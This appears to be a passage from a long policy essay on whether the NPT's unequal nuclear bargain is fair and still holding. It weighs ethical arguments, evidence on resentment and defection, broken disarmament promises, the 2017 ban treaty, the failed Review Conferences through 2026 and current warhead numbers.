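Nye's four conditions are easier for the NPT's five nuclear powers to meet than Tannenwald's. If political circumstances never permit disarmament, the five can meet all of Nye's conditions and keep their weapons for ever. In 2005, Nye thought the NPT came close to reflecting his conditions.

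That would be hard to say now. Nye (2023), in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, recounts how Russia invaded Ukraine in 2014 and 2022, seized territory and used nuclear threats to deter a Western response. His third condition rules out possessing nuclear weapons to support this kind of expansion. Neither his test nor the NPT sets a consequence for a possessor that fails the test.

### Ford's reply

Ford (2011), in *Haves and Have-Nots*, starts from a historical oddity. The Byzantines kept the recipe for Greek fire secret, and their enemies naturally wanted it, but he knows of no Frankish or Persian diplomat who called the secrecy unfair. He thinks the moral complaint about nuclear weapons is both modern and mistaken. His argument has three premises:

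1. Nuclear weapons threaten the survival of human civilisation, which almost no other weapon has done.
2. When so much is at stake, outcomes matter more than fairness, so an unfair arrangement that prevents catastrophe is a perfectly good one.
3. Letting more states have the weapons would spread them more fairly but would not make anyone safer.

He concludes that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons is morally sound even if the states that already have them never disarm. He also argues that the critics face a dilemma. If nuclear weapons are useless, as many disarmers say, then denying them to a state is no great injustice, but if they are decisive, it will be very hard to persuade their owners to give them up.

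The first premise is plainly true of the American and Russian arsenals, which contain most of the world's warheads, but less clearly true of a new nuclear state with ten bombs. Such a state could still start a catastrophe by drawing in a larger power or by prompting its neighbours to arm, as in the sequence Nye cites from China to India to Pakistan. But if the concern is danger to civilisation, the largest existing arsenals come first. Ford partly accepts this, saying that whether anyone should have nuclear weapons is a real moral question but a separate one from fairness.

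The second premise is weaker than it looks because fairness can affect outcomes. Nye, who also judges policies mainly by their consequences, calls himself an "institutional consequentialist", meaning that he counts the long-term damage an action does to useful rules and institutions. If resentment makes governments less willing to uphold the NPT, it matters even to someone who cares only about preventing nuclear war. Ford concedes that complaints about unfairness will keep affecting diplomacy, whether they express real resentment or are "a cynical rationalization" for seeking dangerous weapons. Tannenwald replies that cynicism can't be the whole explanation, since governments that show no interest in the bomb make the same complaints.

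Ford has the stronger argument on the third premise. Nye argues that more nuclear arsenals mean more accidents, more difficult crises and more places from which terrorists might steal a weapon. Foreigners who never agreed to these risks would also bear them. Nye says the idea that nobody would dare attack anyone in a world full of nuclear states, which he calls the porcupine theory, assumes perfect rationality.

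Doyle (2010), in *Kantian nonideal theory and nuclear proliferation*, draws on Kant's views about what morality permits when others are breaking the rules. He argues that a state like Iran could, under strict conditions, permissibly acquire nuclear weapons even though the NPT forbids it. His main example is the war of 1980–88, when Iraq attacked Iran with chemical weapons and Iran's appeals to the Security Council brought no effective help. This doesn't refute Ford, because Doyle is asking what a threatened state may do, while Ford is asking what makes the world safer. Doyle himself reports predictions that Egypt and Saudi Arabia would follow an Iranian bomb with their own. But Doyle does show that Ford's position requires some governments to accept a serious danger for everyone else's benefit, and those governments could reasonably ask for protection in return.

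The third premise also doesn't match the views of the people it is meant to answer. Few non-nuclear members of the NPT say they want more nuclear states. They want the existing ones to disarm, which would remove the inequality without spreading nuclear weapons. Ford replies that disarmers argue mainly from the danger of nuclear weapons, and that the gain in fairness is "just icing".

Even if all three premises are true, they don't single out the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. They imply that few holders are better than many, but not which few, and having tested a nuclear weapon before 1 January 1967 is no evidence of restraint or good judgement. India, Israel, Pakistan or even North Korea could use the argument equally well, because each could say that it already has nuclear weapons and that stability matters more than which states have them. If fewer holders are safer,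 Britain and France might also have to show that their arsenals reduce the danger.

A defender of the five could cite Nye, who says the world cannot go back to a time before nuclear weapons, because if every state agreed to disarm, some would cheat, and the successful cheats would most likely be secretive dictatorships. That is a reason for caution about disarming any state that has the bomb, so it doesn't give a special right to those that had it by 1967.

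Bass (2020), in *Just and Unjust Proliferation*, proposes a standard based on conduct instead of dates. The least bad new nuclear state would be acting in self-defence against a radical enemy, after exhausting its reasonable conventional and diplomatic options. Its government would be accountable to its own people. It would not use the weapons for blackmail, deploy them in destabilising ways or help others get them, and it would work to settle its conflicts so that it could disarm quickly. Bass finds that most arguments for new arsenals fail this test, as do the arguments for keeping many of the old ones, and he thinks the present distribution of nuclear weapons cannot be justified. Ford's case for stopping the next nuclear state can still hold if Bass is right, but it does not entitle the five recognised nuclear states to their weapons.

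### Does resentment change what governments do?

A government that resents the treaty can respond in at least three ways. It can build a bomb, remain a loyal member but refuse new duties such as stricter inspections, or decline to help punish states that cheat. People who disagree about whether fairness matters often have different responses in mind. Ford's side usually says that states decide whether to build the bomb on grounds of security, while Tannenwald worries mostly about the two kinds of refusal.

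Knopf (2012), in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, tried to list every argument for and against a link between disarmament by the nuclear powers and restraint by other states. He grouped the arguments under security, institutions, norms, domestic politics and psychology. His summary for policymakers, the Belfer Center's *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, distinguishes between possible direct and indirect links. In a direct link, a nuclear power's actions push another state to build a bomb. In an indirect link, the nuclear powers' failure to disarm makes other states less willing to enforce the rules, which makes it easier for a third state to build one.

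Some sceptics deny that disarmament affects proliferation, and others expect American disarmament to frighten allies into arming themselves. Knopf is not very worried about the second possibility. In a research project he led, allies judged American guarantees by the quality of the relationship, defence cooperation and consultation, and tended not to focus on the size of the arsenal.

Knopf concludes that a visible commitment to disarmament would help non-proliferation, though the effect is "likely to be modest". He thinks fairness is the best reason to expect any effect. People react strongly to broken promises and unequal treatment, so governments may withhold cooperation even when they would be worse off if another state got the bomb. He adds that non-nuclear states pay less attention to the number of warheads than to signs that the owners mean to keep them indefinitely, such as the US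 Senate's failure to ratify the treaty banning nuclear tests. That could explain why large American and Russian cuts since the Cold War have earned so little goodwill.

Knopf weighs arguments but does not test them against data. He reasons that some link probably exists because the "no link" arguments do not hold everywhere. This is doubtful, since an argument against a link can fail in a particular case even if no link exists there. His example of India is more persuasive. India's regional rival, China, is one of the five, which weakens the sceptics' claim that the behaviour of the five is irrelevant because regional rivalries drive proliferation.

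### Building a bomb

Very few states have defected. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal, and that no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. In the 1960s people predicted 20 to 25 nuclear states. Scheinman (2021) notes that the number was about the same as thirty years earlier, though South Africa had left the group and North Korea had joined it.

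It is hard to establish whether the treaty deserves the credit, because states choose whether to join. A government that never wanted the bomb can join and stay non-nuclear, which makes the treaty look effective even if it changed nothing. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to deal with this problem in 2016. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains that they treated each country in each year as one observation, estimated how likely the country was to have ratified the treaty given its other characteristics, and then matched members with very similar non-members. In the matched sample, the estimated chance that a country was pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members.

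Of 13 earlier statistical studies, 6 found less proliferation among members and 7 found mixed results or no significant relationship. Matching can correct only for factors researchers can observe, and a government that wants the bomb has good reason to hide that. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that hidden factors would have to be quite large to reverse their result. CSIS calls theirs the most credible statistical answer so far, but suspects that no method can settle the question. Their estimate is still useful here because it covers the treaty with its unequal rules. If it is roughly right, a ban can restrain its members even if they resent it. It doesn't show whether an equal ban would have worked better.

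The participation condition shows how resentment can be widespread while defections are so few. Resentment counts toward D, the harm from lower status. For the invented ally under a nuclear umbrella, joining was worth 6 and building 4, so D would have to rise from 1 to more than 3 before the ally refused to join. A state with no prospect of a bomb would have to resent the treaty more than it valued everything it got from membership. Resentment alone will tip only governments that are already close to indifferent between joining and refusing.

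Mohan's impression of the members is consistent with the record of withdrawals. He judges that a large majority of the Non-Aligned Movement, the bloc of mostly developing countries that joined neither side in the Cold War, is "quite comfortable" with the treaty's inequity. Its diplomats complain vigorously at conferences, but he says they have little influence on leaders and security officials at home. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences published his essay, but the judgement is his own, and he offers no survey or list of governments to support it. He also comes from a country that stayed outside the treaty.

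Some governments may strongly resent the rules but comply because defying them would do them more harm. Bell et al. (2023) attribute much of the success of non-proliferation to American military, economic and nuclear-industrial power, which has changed the incentives of states considering a bomb. Bleek and Lorber found that nuclear guarantees reduce allies' incentive to build their own weapons, according to Gartzke and Kroenig's introduction to a set of studies on nuclear policy.

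North Korea is the clearest case of a member that defected, and resentment of unequal rules explains little of its defection. Mohan says states explore the bomb because they fear their neighbours or fear that a great power will overthrow them, and that North Korea has also used its programme to extract political concessions. He mentions a lesson that sceptics drew from Libya, whose leader gave up his nuclear programme to improve relations with the West and then faced Western intervention in 2011. Such fear is close to the first of Tannenwald's four complaints, unequal security, which is the only one that plausibly leads a state to build a bomb. But here a grievance about fairness is hard to tell from ordinary fear, because a government that expected an invasion would want a deterrent even under an equal treaty.

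**Iran** has complained about the inequality more than almost any other member. Tannenwald points out that enriching uranium for peaceful purposes doesn't in itself breach the NPT, and that other governments condemned Iran for violating its inspection agreement. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its programme and exceptionally intrusive inspections in return for relief from sanctions. The United States abandoned the deal in 2018, and Iran then expanded its enrichment. Other states' offers and threats can explain these changes, but the NPT's discriminatory rules can't, because they were the same throughout. The deal did let Iran continue some enrichment, and recognition of what Iran calls its right probably made signing easier, but this is a much smaller role for grievance than Iran's speeches suggest.

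**India** never joined the treaty, so strictly speaking it never defected. Its leaders have cited discrimination as a reason both for staying out and for building an arsenal, and they say India will sign only when the five recognized nuclear states accept a firm timetable for disarmament. The officials' private papers from 1968 suggest that these principles were partly a cover for India's interests. But the two also overlapped, because the treaty let China keep nuclear weapons, which made the unequal rule a security problem for India.

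### Refusing new duties

Tannenwald says non-nuclear states have resisted stronger inspections, tighter rules on withdrawal and plans for multinational fuel plants. At the 2010 Review Conference, the nuclear powers could not persuade the non-aligned members to accept enhanced inspections. In April 2013, Brazil's delegate told a preparatory meeting that members should reject anything that would "further increase the imbalance" between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

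Tannenwald considers the evidence strong that governments refuse new measures because they consider them unfair, not because they doubt the measures would work. But most of that evidence is what delegates say in public, and "unfair" is a more respectable objection than "expensive" or "inconvenient". Brazil, for example, enriches uranium and has its own reasons for keeping inspectors at a distance. Tannenwald accepts that security and economic interests play some part. The non-aligned members refused to make the Additional Protocol, the main instrument of stricter inspection, compulsory for everyone. The protocol is a voluntary agreement that gives the IAEA more information and wider access, and by 2023 more than 140 states had brought one into force. Many of the governments that refused to make it compulsory have therefore accepted it for themselves.

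South Korea is a good test because it is a close American ally, protected by the US nuclear umbrella. An agreement from the 1970s barred it from enriching uranium or reprocessing American-supplied fuel. It wanted the ban lifted to compete as a global supplier of nuclear technology, and in April 2013 the two governments postponed their deadline for a new agreement because they could not settle the issue. Korean leaders were less bothered by the privileges of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states than by those of Japan, another American ally without nuclear weapons, which the United States allowed to enrich and reprocess. Hahm Chaibong, who led a research institute in Seoul, called it "just unfair" to deny South Korea the technology for fear that it might behave like the North. The American caution has some historical basis, as Bass lists South Korea among the states that broke their NPT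 commitments with secret nuclear work.

South Korea kept bargaining and did not threaten to leave the treaty. In a joint statement in November 2025, Washington said it supported a process that would lead to civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea. In October 2010 Argentina's president, Cristina Kirchner, announced without seeking foreign approval that the country would reopen an enrichment plant it had closed in the 1980s. She said Argentina was recovering a right it should never have renounced. The United Arab Emirates had no enrichment industry to lose and accepted the American terms.

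Members can also object to how well states outside the treaty do. In July 2005 President George W. Bush agreed to open nuclear trade with India if it separated its civil facilities from its military ones and put the civil ones under inspection. The United States had refused for three decades to sell nuclear goods to countries outside the NPT. The deal also needed an exemption from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a cartel of exporting states formed largely in response to India's first nuclear test. The group granted the exemption in September 2008, and India kept its weapons and could go on making more.

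ElBaradei supported the deal because it brought more reactors under inspection, and Indian leaders said it corrected an old injustice. To many NPT members it suggested that a state could refuse the treaty, build a bomb and still get the civil technology that was supposed to reward restraint. Under the participation condition, such access weakens the reason to join. If the invented ally could get 2 of its 3 units of outside help without joining, the value of refusing would rise from 4 to 6, the same as the value of joining. But the waiver named only India, so other governments could not count on the same treatment, and no member left the treaty because of it.

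Pakistan, another nuclear-armed state outside the treaty, asked for the same exemption and did not get it. It then blocked negotiations on a treaty to end the production of plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons. It could do this because the UN's disarmament forum in Geneva works by consensus. Its delegate blamed the "discriminatory waiver" and said that the Indian deal would widen the gap between the two countries' stockpiles. The stockpile complaint is about security, and Pakistan might have blocked the talks for that reason alone, but the waiver made both complaints more convincing. According to Mohan, China also responded by offering Pakistan more reactors, despite its earlier assurances to the suppliers' group.

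### Refusing to help punish violators

Tannenwald's most serious charge is that the nuclear powers cannot get other members to care enough about cheating by Iran and North Korea. A senior American official argued that slow disarmament would merely disappoint people, while an Iranian arsenal would be an "existential threat" to the treaty. Many non-nuclear governments rank these two problems differently. Egypt's delegation walked out of a preparatory meeting in April 2013 because a promised conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction had not taken place. That conference would have had to deal with Israel's arsenal. Egypt's ambassador said his country could not keep honouring concessions it had made in return for promises that others ignored. Discussion of Israel and disarmament also left such meetings less time for Iran.

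That is real resentment from a government that was not building a bomb, and it lost the treaty some cooperation. It's harder to find a case where such resentment saved a violator from punishment. The Security Council decides on binding sanctions, and its permanent members have usually been the ones reluctant to impose them. Mohan recalls that the United States tolerated Pakistan's secret programme in the 1980s because it needed Pakistani help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Doyle describes Russia and China resisting tougher sanctions on Iran in late 2009. The treaty exempts all three of those governments from its ban, so resentment of its unequal rules cannot explain their reluctance.

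## How has the nuclear bargain been renewed, and how strong is it in 2026?

The governments that resented the NPT had one chance to keep it temporary, when its first twenty-five-year term ended in 1995, but the parties made it permanent. The excluded states have since obtained several more promises of disarmament, most of which the nuclear powers have not kept.

### The 1995 extension

The conference met in New York in April and May 1995 under Jayantha Dhanapala, a Sri Lankan diplomat. The United States and its allies wanted an indefinite extension without conditions. Canada found more than a hundred co-sponsors for a resolution proposing this, which needed only roughly 90 votes to pass.

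The holdouts wanted different things. Indonesia and about ten other states, including Iran, Malaysia and Nigeria, proposed extending the treaty in twenty-five-year terms, each beginning automatically unless a majority voted against it. Mexico would accept a permanent treaty but wanted disarmament measures attached. Egypt and other Arab governments did not want to renounce nuclear weapons permanently while Israel stayed outside the treaty and kept its own. Non-aligned ministers met in Bandung, Indonesia, during the conference but could not agree on a common position. South Africa, which had dismantled its small arsenal before joining the treaty in 1991, supported indefinite extension and suggested that the parties also adopt principles by which they could later judge one another.

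Dhanapala assembled a package from these demands:

- **Principles and objectives.** The parties were to complete a treaty banning nuclear tests by 1996 and begin talks at once on ending the production of bomb material. The nuclear powers were to pursue "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce their arsenals.
- **Stronger reviews.** Review Conferences would continue every five years, with a preparatory meeting in each of the three years before. They would set future goals as well as judge past conduct.
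- **A resolution on the Middle East.** Russia, Britain and the United States sponsored a call for every state in the region to join the NPT and work towards a zone free of weapons of mass destruction. An earlier Arab draft had named Israel, but the final text did not.

The parties adopted the package and the extension without a vote. The decision on extension recorded that a majority in favour existed, so opponents never had to say whether they supported it. The extension was also unconditional, so the treaty would stay in force even if no one kept the other promises.

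Under Indonesia's plan, the parties would have faced the same choice again in 2020 and could have refused to renew the treaty if the nuclear powers had done too little. A dissatisfied member can still withdraw on its own or block a conference document, but since 1995 the parties have no longer had to renew the treaty for it to continue.

The non-nuclear members probably gave up less leverage than this suggests. Ending the treaty would have released their neighbours from it too, and the restraint of rivals (R in the participation condition) is a large part of what most members gain. Their threat to end it was therefore not very credible. Still, even a deadline backed by a doubtful threat gave the nuclear powers a reason to have something to show by then. They offered the package when they needed agreement, and shortly before the conference all five gave new assurances about not using nuclear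 weapons against non-nuclear members. Once the treaty was permanent, they had less reason to do what they had promised.

### The promises of 2000 and 2010

At the 2000 Review Conference, the five nuclear-weapon states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals, one of thirteen "practical steps" towards disarmament. The New Agenda Coalition, a group of pro-disarmament states that included Egypt, Ireland, Mexico and South Africa, had negotiated much of the text with them. Another of the steps was to preserve the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, which the United States left in 2002. The 2005 conference ended without an agreed document.

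The parties tried again in 2010 with a 64-point Action Plan. It reaffirmed the thirteen steps but made them part of a larger bargain that also covered non-proliferation and peaceful uses, according to *Unpacking the challenge of consensus at the NPT Review Conference* by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The plan also endorsed a 2012 conference on the Middle Eastern zone promised in 1995.

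| Promise | When made | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A treaty banning all nuclear tests | 1995, repeated in 2000 and 2010 | Opened for signature in 1996 but not in force; the United States never ratified it and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 |
| A treaty ending production of bomb material | 1995, repeated in 2000 and 2010 | No treaty, and no draft under negotiation |
| A Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction | 1995, with a conference promised for 2012 | The 2012 conference never met |
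| Elimination of the five arsenals | 2000, reaffirmed in 2010 | All five are modernising or expanding their forces |
| Further Russian and American cuts | 2000 and 2010 | New START limited deployed warheads but expired in February 2026 |

The parties have fallen short even on procedure. In 2000 they decided that the last preparatory meeting before each conference should try to produce agreed recommendations, but none has, as the Arms Control Association's *Waiting for Godot at the 2026 NPT Review Conference* points out. At another preparatory meeting for the 2026 conference, according to the United Nations record, the non-aligned states listed the undertakings of 1995, 2000 and 2010 and complained that the nuclear powers had made no progress on any of them.

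That complaint is too sweeping, because the five recognised nuclear states stopped explosive testing after 1996, and Russia and the United States dismantled thousands of warheads. But they did little to bind themselves to continue the test halt or the dismantling.

### An equal ban made in protest

Disappointment with the 2010 plan led to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. In 2013 and 2014, Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences on what nuclear explosions do to people, where non-nuclear governments could discuss the weapons without waiting for the nuclear powers to propose a timetable. On 7 July 2017, 122 states adopted the new treaty. *The Road to Prohibition* (Egeland 2017), an Oxford doctoral thesis, describes diplomats cheering and jumping up and down behind their desks, although every nuclear-armed state and most of their allies had boycotted the talks.

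Members may not develop, test, make, possess, host, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed state can join before it disarms, but it must then destroy its weapons under an agreed plan, within a ten-year limit set by the members. The same rule would apply to the United States and North Korea. This resembles the Chemical Weapons Convention, except that states with large chemical stockpiles joined that convention.

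By December 2026, 101 countries had joined the nuclear weapons ban treaty or were joining it, according to Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026). None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, nor have the NATO countries, Japan, South Korea or Australia, which rely on the American nuclear umbrella. Nearly all the members had already renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT, so the central ban changes little for them. Their new duties mostly concern other countries' weapons, such as refusing to host them, and helping victims. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that governments at the first review conference, which ended on 4 December, agreed to help communities harmed by nuclear tests but postponed setting up a trust fund.

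The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) has not removed any warheads, but neither has it drawn members out of the NPT, as some critics feared it would. Many of its supporters see it as a way to reinforce Article VI, the NPT's disarmament clause, according to the European Leadership Network's *Why the NPT and TPNW must work together to prevent nuclear insecurity*. The TPNW also requires members to keep at least their existing IAEA safeguards. A government that resents the NPT's unequal terms can therefore join a treaty with the same rules for every member and still benefit from its neighbours' restraint under the NPT.

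### Three failed Review Conferences

Review Conferences adopt their final documents by consensus, so any party can block one. The conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 all failed to adopt one. Earlier conferences had failed too, but never three in a row. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) gives the immediate causes. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on the Middle Eastern zone. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. In 2026 the United States and Iran could not agree on a sentence about Iran.

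The 2026 conference opened in New York on 27 April, and 130 states took part. Its president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, hoped to avoid the usual quarrels with a short draft about general principles, but delegations put their own priorities back in. He cut the text from thirteen pages in the first draft to eight in the fifth, and dropped paragraphs on North Korea's weapons and the Zaporizhzhia plant, apparently because Russia objected. The five nuclear-weapon states disagreed about testing and about one another's arsenals, but they worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments.

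One sentence in the final draft said "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". This added little legally, because Article II already bars every non-nuclear member from acquiring them. Iran refused to be singled out and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under IAEA safeguards. The American delegation insisted on keeping the language about Iran. On 22 May Do announced that there was no consensus and did not put the draft forward, so neither government had to veto it in public. He then asked the parties to agree at least on improving the review process, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that too, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). The next conference is due in 2031.

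Nuclear-weapon states blocked agreement in 2015 and 2022, and one of them was on one side of the 2026 dispute. The failures were therefore not a revolt by the excluded states, many of which were willing to accept a document much weaker than the one they had won in 2010. Broken promises still played some part, because the 2015 dispute was about the zone that the Arab states had been promised in return for the 1995 extension. Wan (2026), in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*, also warns that blaming Iran for the latest failure hides the shortcomings of the draft.

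Delegations in 2026 were also smaller than usual, and only four countries sent a minister to give their opening statement. The European Leadership Network's *The NPT after New York* counts this as gradual disengagement.

### Warheads and the end of New START

New START was the last treaty limiting Russian and American strategic weapons, the long-range ones each country could use against the other's homeland. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and provided for inspections. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Moscow offered to respect the limits for another year, but *A Broken Bargain?*, an essay the London think tank BASIC published after the conference, reports that Washington had not reciprocated. Moscow and Washington first agreed to ceilings in 1972, but no treaty now caps their arsenals, the two largest in the world.

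The world had roughly 39,000 nuclear warheads when the NPT opened for signature in 1968. The number rose to more than 70,000 in the mid-1980s and then fell steeply. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that nine states had 12,187 between them in January 2026. That is less than a third of the 1968 figure and about a sixth of the peak.

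The total includes about 2,440 retired warheads waiting to be dismantled. The other 9,745 are in military stockpiles. That number has grown by 473, or about 5 per cent, since its low of 9,272 in 2017, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). In 2025 the world total fell by 144, but the number available for use rose. SIPRI expects the total to start rising too, because dismantlement is slowing and deployment is speeding up.

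| | Warheads, January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Total, including retired | 12,187 |
| In military stockpiles | 9,745 |
| Deployed on missiles or at bomber bases | 4,012 |
| On high alert | 2,100–2,200 |

Russia and the United States hold about 83 per cent of stockpiled warheads. China has around 620 and is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country, but even if it passes 1,000 by 2030, it will have only about a quarter as many as either Russia or the United States. In March 2026 President Macron ordered an increase in the French arsenal and said France would stop disclosing its size. Britain had already stopped publishing its figure.

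Defenders of the nuclear powers can cite the fall in warhead numbers since 1968, and critics can cite the rise since 2017. The NPT deserves little direct credit for the fall. Egeland says no warhead has ever been dismantled as a direct result of multilateral negotiations. The large cuts came from agreements between Moscow and Washington and from decisions each made alone, mostly as the Cold War was ending.

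### Are broken promises draining the treaty's authority?

BASIC's essay argues that the nuclear powers increasingly treat non-proliferation and disarmament as separate duties, pressing Iran, North Korea and possible future nuclear states to show restraint while their own disarmament stalls. The essay says the treaty keeps its legal force but loses legitimacy, and its members trust one another less. SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, expects this to make it harder for members to address problems in the Middle East and East Asia together.

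Pretorius and Sauer (2022), in *When is it legitimate to abandon the NPT?*, go further and argue that non-nuclear states could legitimately leave the NPT to press for an order in which nuclear weapons are illegal for everyone. They judge legitimacy by three tests from the political theorist David Beetham: whether an institution follows its own rules, whether its members can justify those rules by beliefs they share, and whether members show their consent by what they do. They think the NPT does badly on the second test because non-nuclear states accepted a temporary inequality that now looks permanent. Members have complained from inside the treaty, which the economist Albert Hirschman called "voice", but the nuclear powers have not listened, so the remaining option is to leave, which he called "exit".

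Such an exit need not lead to new arsenals, since a state that belonged to the 2017 treaty would still be barred from building any. But its neighbours might not belong, and if they also left the NPT, neither treaty would restrain them. No government has yet left the NPT in this way. North Korea, the only state to announce its withdrawal, wanted nuclear weapons.

The history of the Review Conferences also fits this reading poorly. The parties agreed on a final document in 1985, when the world's arsenals were close to their peak, but failed to agree on one in 2015, when the number of usable warheads was near its lowest since the Cold War. UNIDIR notes that agreement in 1985 was conditional, so it may have hidden real discontent. Still, if slow disarmament were the main cause of failure, one would expect almost the opposite record. Relations among the great powers don't easily explain 1985 either,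 but they do fit the agreements of 1995, 2000 and 2010.

### Do members stay because they gain?

*The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!* (Horovitz and Schneider, 2026), written for a German foreign-policy institute, separates the treaty's strategic core from the diplomacy built on it. At the core, each non-nuclear state gives up the bomb expecting others to do the same, and the nuclear powers keep the number of nuclear-armed states small. The promises of disarmament and civil nuclear technology came later in the negotiations. The treaty's conferences are mostly about those promises, while defence ministries care mostly about the core, so a conference can fail without changing any government's reasons for staying in the treaty.

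As evidence, Horovitz and Schneider report that delegations did not turn against the NPT after the talks collapsed in May, and stressed its value in their closing statements. This is weak evidence, because the argument dismisses diplomats' complaints about disarmament as ritual, and their praise for the treaty may be ritual too. The membership record is better evidence. More than twenty states have considered nuclear weapons since the treaty took effect, and of those only India, Pakistan and North Korea have them today.

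**Violations as a source of strength.** Smetana and O'Mahoney (2021), in *NPT as an antifragile system*, make a bolder claim. "Antifragile", a term from the writer Nassim Taleb, describes something that improves under stress, as a muscle does with exercise. When a state breaks a rule, they argue, the others may respond in four ways that strengthen it:

1. They condemn the violator together, which reaffirms the rule.
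2. Their shared response binds them more closely.
3. They clarify what the rule means.
4. They create new rules or institutions to prevent a repeat.

They also say it would count against their view if a violation damaged the regime, either by reducing its membership or by leading its members to pursue less ambitious goals.

The first case is India's nuclear test of May 1974. India called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and pointed out that it had broken no treaty, but other governments largely rejected the excuse. The main practical result was the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The second case is the discovery in the 1990s that Iraq, an NPT member, had run a secret weapons programme. The IAEA developed the Additional Protocol because its inspectors had been checking only the facilities Iraq declared.

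Both examples are convincing, but two cases of adaptation cannot show how often regimes adapt. By the membership test, North Korea's departure looks like a failure. Smetana and O'Mahoney also accept that a system can absorb only so much stress at once and needs time to recover, which is discouraging in 2026. Both repairs also put new limits on the states without nuclear weapons, as Mohan says such measures nearly always do, so adaptation may worsen the grievance that Pretorius and Sauer worry about.

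**Are the two sides moving apart?** If anger over disarmament were pulling the treaty to pieces, nuclear and non-nuclear governments should sound less and less alike. Barnum and Lo (2020), in *Is the NPT unraveling?*, tested this on the statements countries made at Review Conferences. They used Wordfish, a method that political scientists developed to place parties on a scale by the words in their manifestos. It models the expected number of times word j appears in statement i as

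λᵢⱼ = exp(αᵢ + ψⱼ + βⱼθᵢ)

Here αᵢ adjusts for the length of the statement and ψⱼ for how common the word is in general. The speaker's position on the scale is θᵢ, and βⱼ measures how strongly use of the word depends on it. The program finds the values that best fit the word counts, using no prior information about each country's views.

Suppose that "disarmament" has a β of 1, and that two countries at positions 0.5 and −0.5 give equally long speeches. The first country should use the word about 2.7 times as often as the second (e^(0.5+0.5)).

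Barnum and Lo interpreted their scale as running from an emphasis on non-proliferation to an emphasis on disarmament. They found little evidence that nuclear-weapon states and other states were growing further apart. This is a real problem for the claim that the treaty is unravelling because the two groups' preferences are diverging, though the gap may still have been large. The study was published in 2020, so it doesn't cover the 2022 and 2026 conferences. Governments could also keep giving much the same speeches at NPT meetings while shifting their effort elsewhere, as many did when they negotiated the 2017 treaty.

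### New institutions in place of disarmament

Egeland's thesis suggests how unkept promises and a stable membership can go together. He recorded the changes in disarmament institutions between 1969 and 2017 and found that they came in three waves, each during a crisis in the legitimacy of the nuclear order:

- **1975–1978.** Non-aligned states regrouped after the first Review Conference and obtained a special session of the UN General Assembly on disarmament and a reform of the Geneva negotiating forum.
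- **1991–1999.** This wave included the 1995 package, the test-ban treaty and a case at the International Court of Justice. The court advised in 1996 that states must pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith and bring them to a conclusion.
- **2013–2017.** The conferences on the effects of nuclear weapons led to the ban treaty.

Egeland argues that the excluded states were seeking recognition as equals. A new forum gave them a voice and a way to resist their lower status, even when it led to no disarmament. But each wave of new forums also made the unequal order easier to live with, which helped preserve it. He thinks the 2017 treaty might break the cycle because it rejects the legal distinction between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

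The new institutions reduced the harm from lower status (D in the participation condition) while requiring the nuclear powers to give up almost nothing. The cheering in 2017 supports Egeland, since the delegates knew that no nuclear-armed state was going to sign. But they may instead have been celebrating a first step, hoping that the treaty would stigmatise the weapons and so lead to cuts later. Many governments surely had both motives, which are hard to separate. If Egeland is right, though, new meetings should lose their value once members conclude that nothing will follow from them, and the low attendance in 2026 may be an early sign of this.

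### Where a real break could come from

In an earlier article, Horovitz examined three dangers: a chain reaction in which one new nuclear state prompts others, a challenge to the nuclear order by a major power, and weaker enforcement. He concluded that the treaty was unlikely to face a fundamental threat in the foreseeable future. He and Schneider are less confident in 2026. They write that Russia has used nuclear threats to protect a war of conquest in Ukraine, and that Russia and China have become less strict with North Korea and Iran. They also think the United States has become a less predictable protector.

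The governments now debating nuclear weapons are mostly American allies that feel threatened by Russia or China. Horovitz and Schneider observe that other states complain more loudly about the treaty's inequality. Politicians in Poland, Finland, Sweden and Germany have discussed whether their countries might need nuclear options independent of the United States and France, and South Korea and Japan are having similar debates. These debates fit the participation condition, in which the invented ally refused to join once its protector left.

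Iran is the other obvious candidate to leave. Horovitz and Schneider judge that its withdrawal would not necessarily destroy the treaty unless it set off widespread proliferation or led the major powers to give up on restraint. Saudi Arabia's decision would matter a great deal. It has kept open the option of enriching uranium, and in 2025 it signed a defence pact with nuclear-armed Pakistan, though it is unclear whether Pakistan's nuclear umbrella now covers Saudi Arabia.

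European allies have so far responded by increasing their protection. France has begun nuclear consultations and joint exercises with Britain, Germany, Poland, Sweden and several other countries, while keeping sole control of its weapons. As of August 2026, no American ally was known to have decided to build a bomb.

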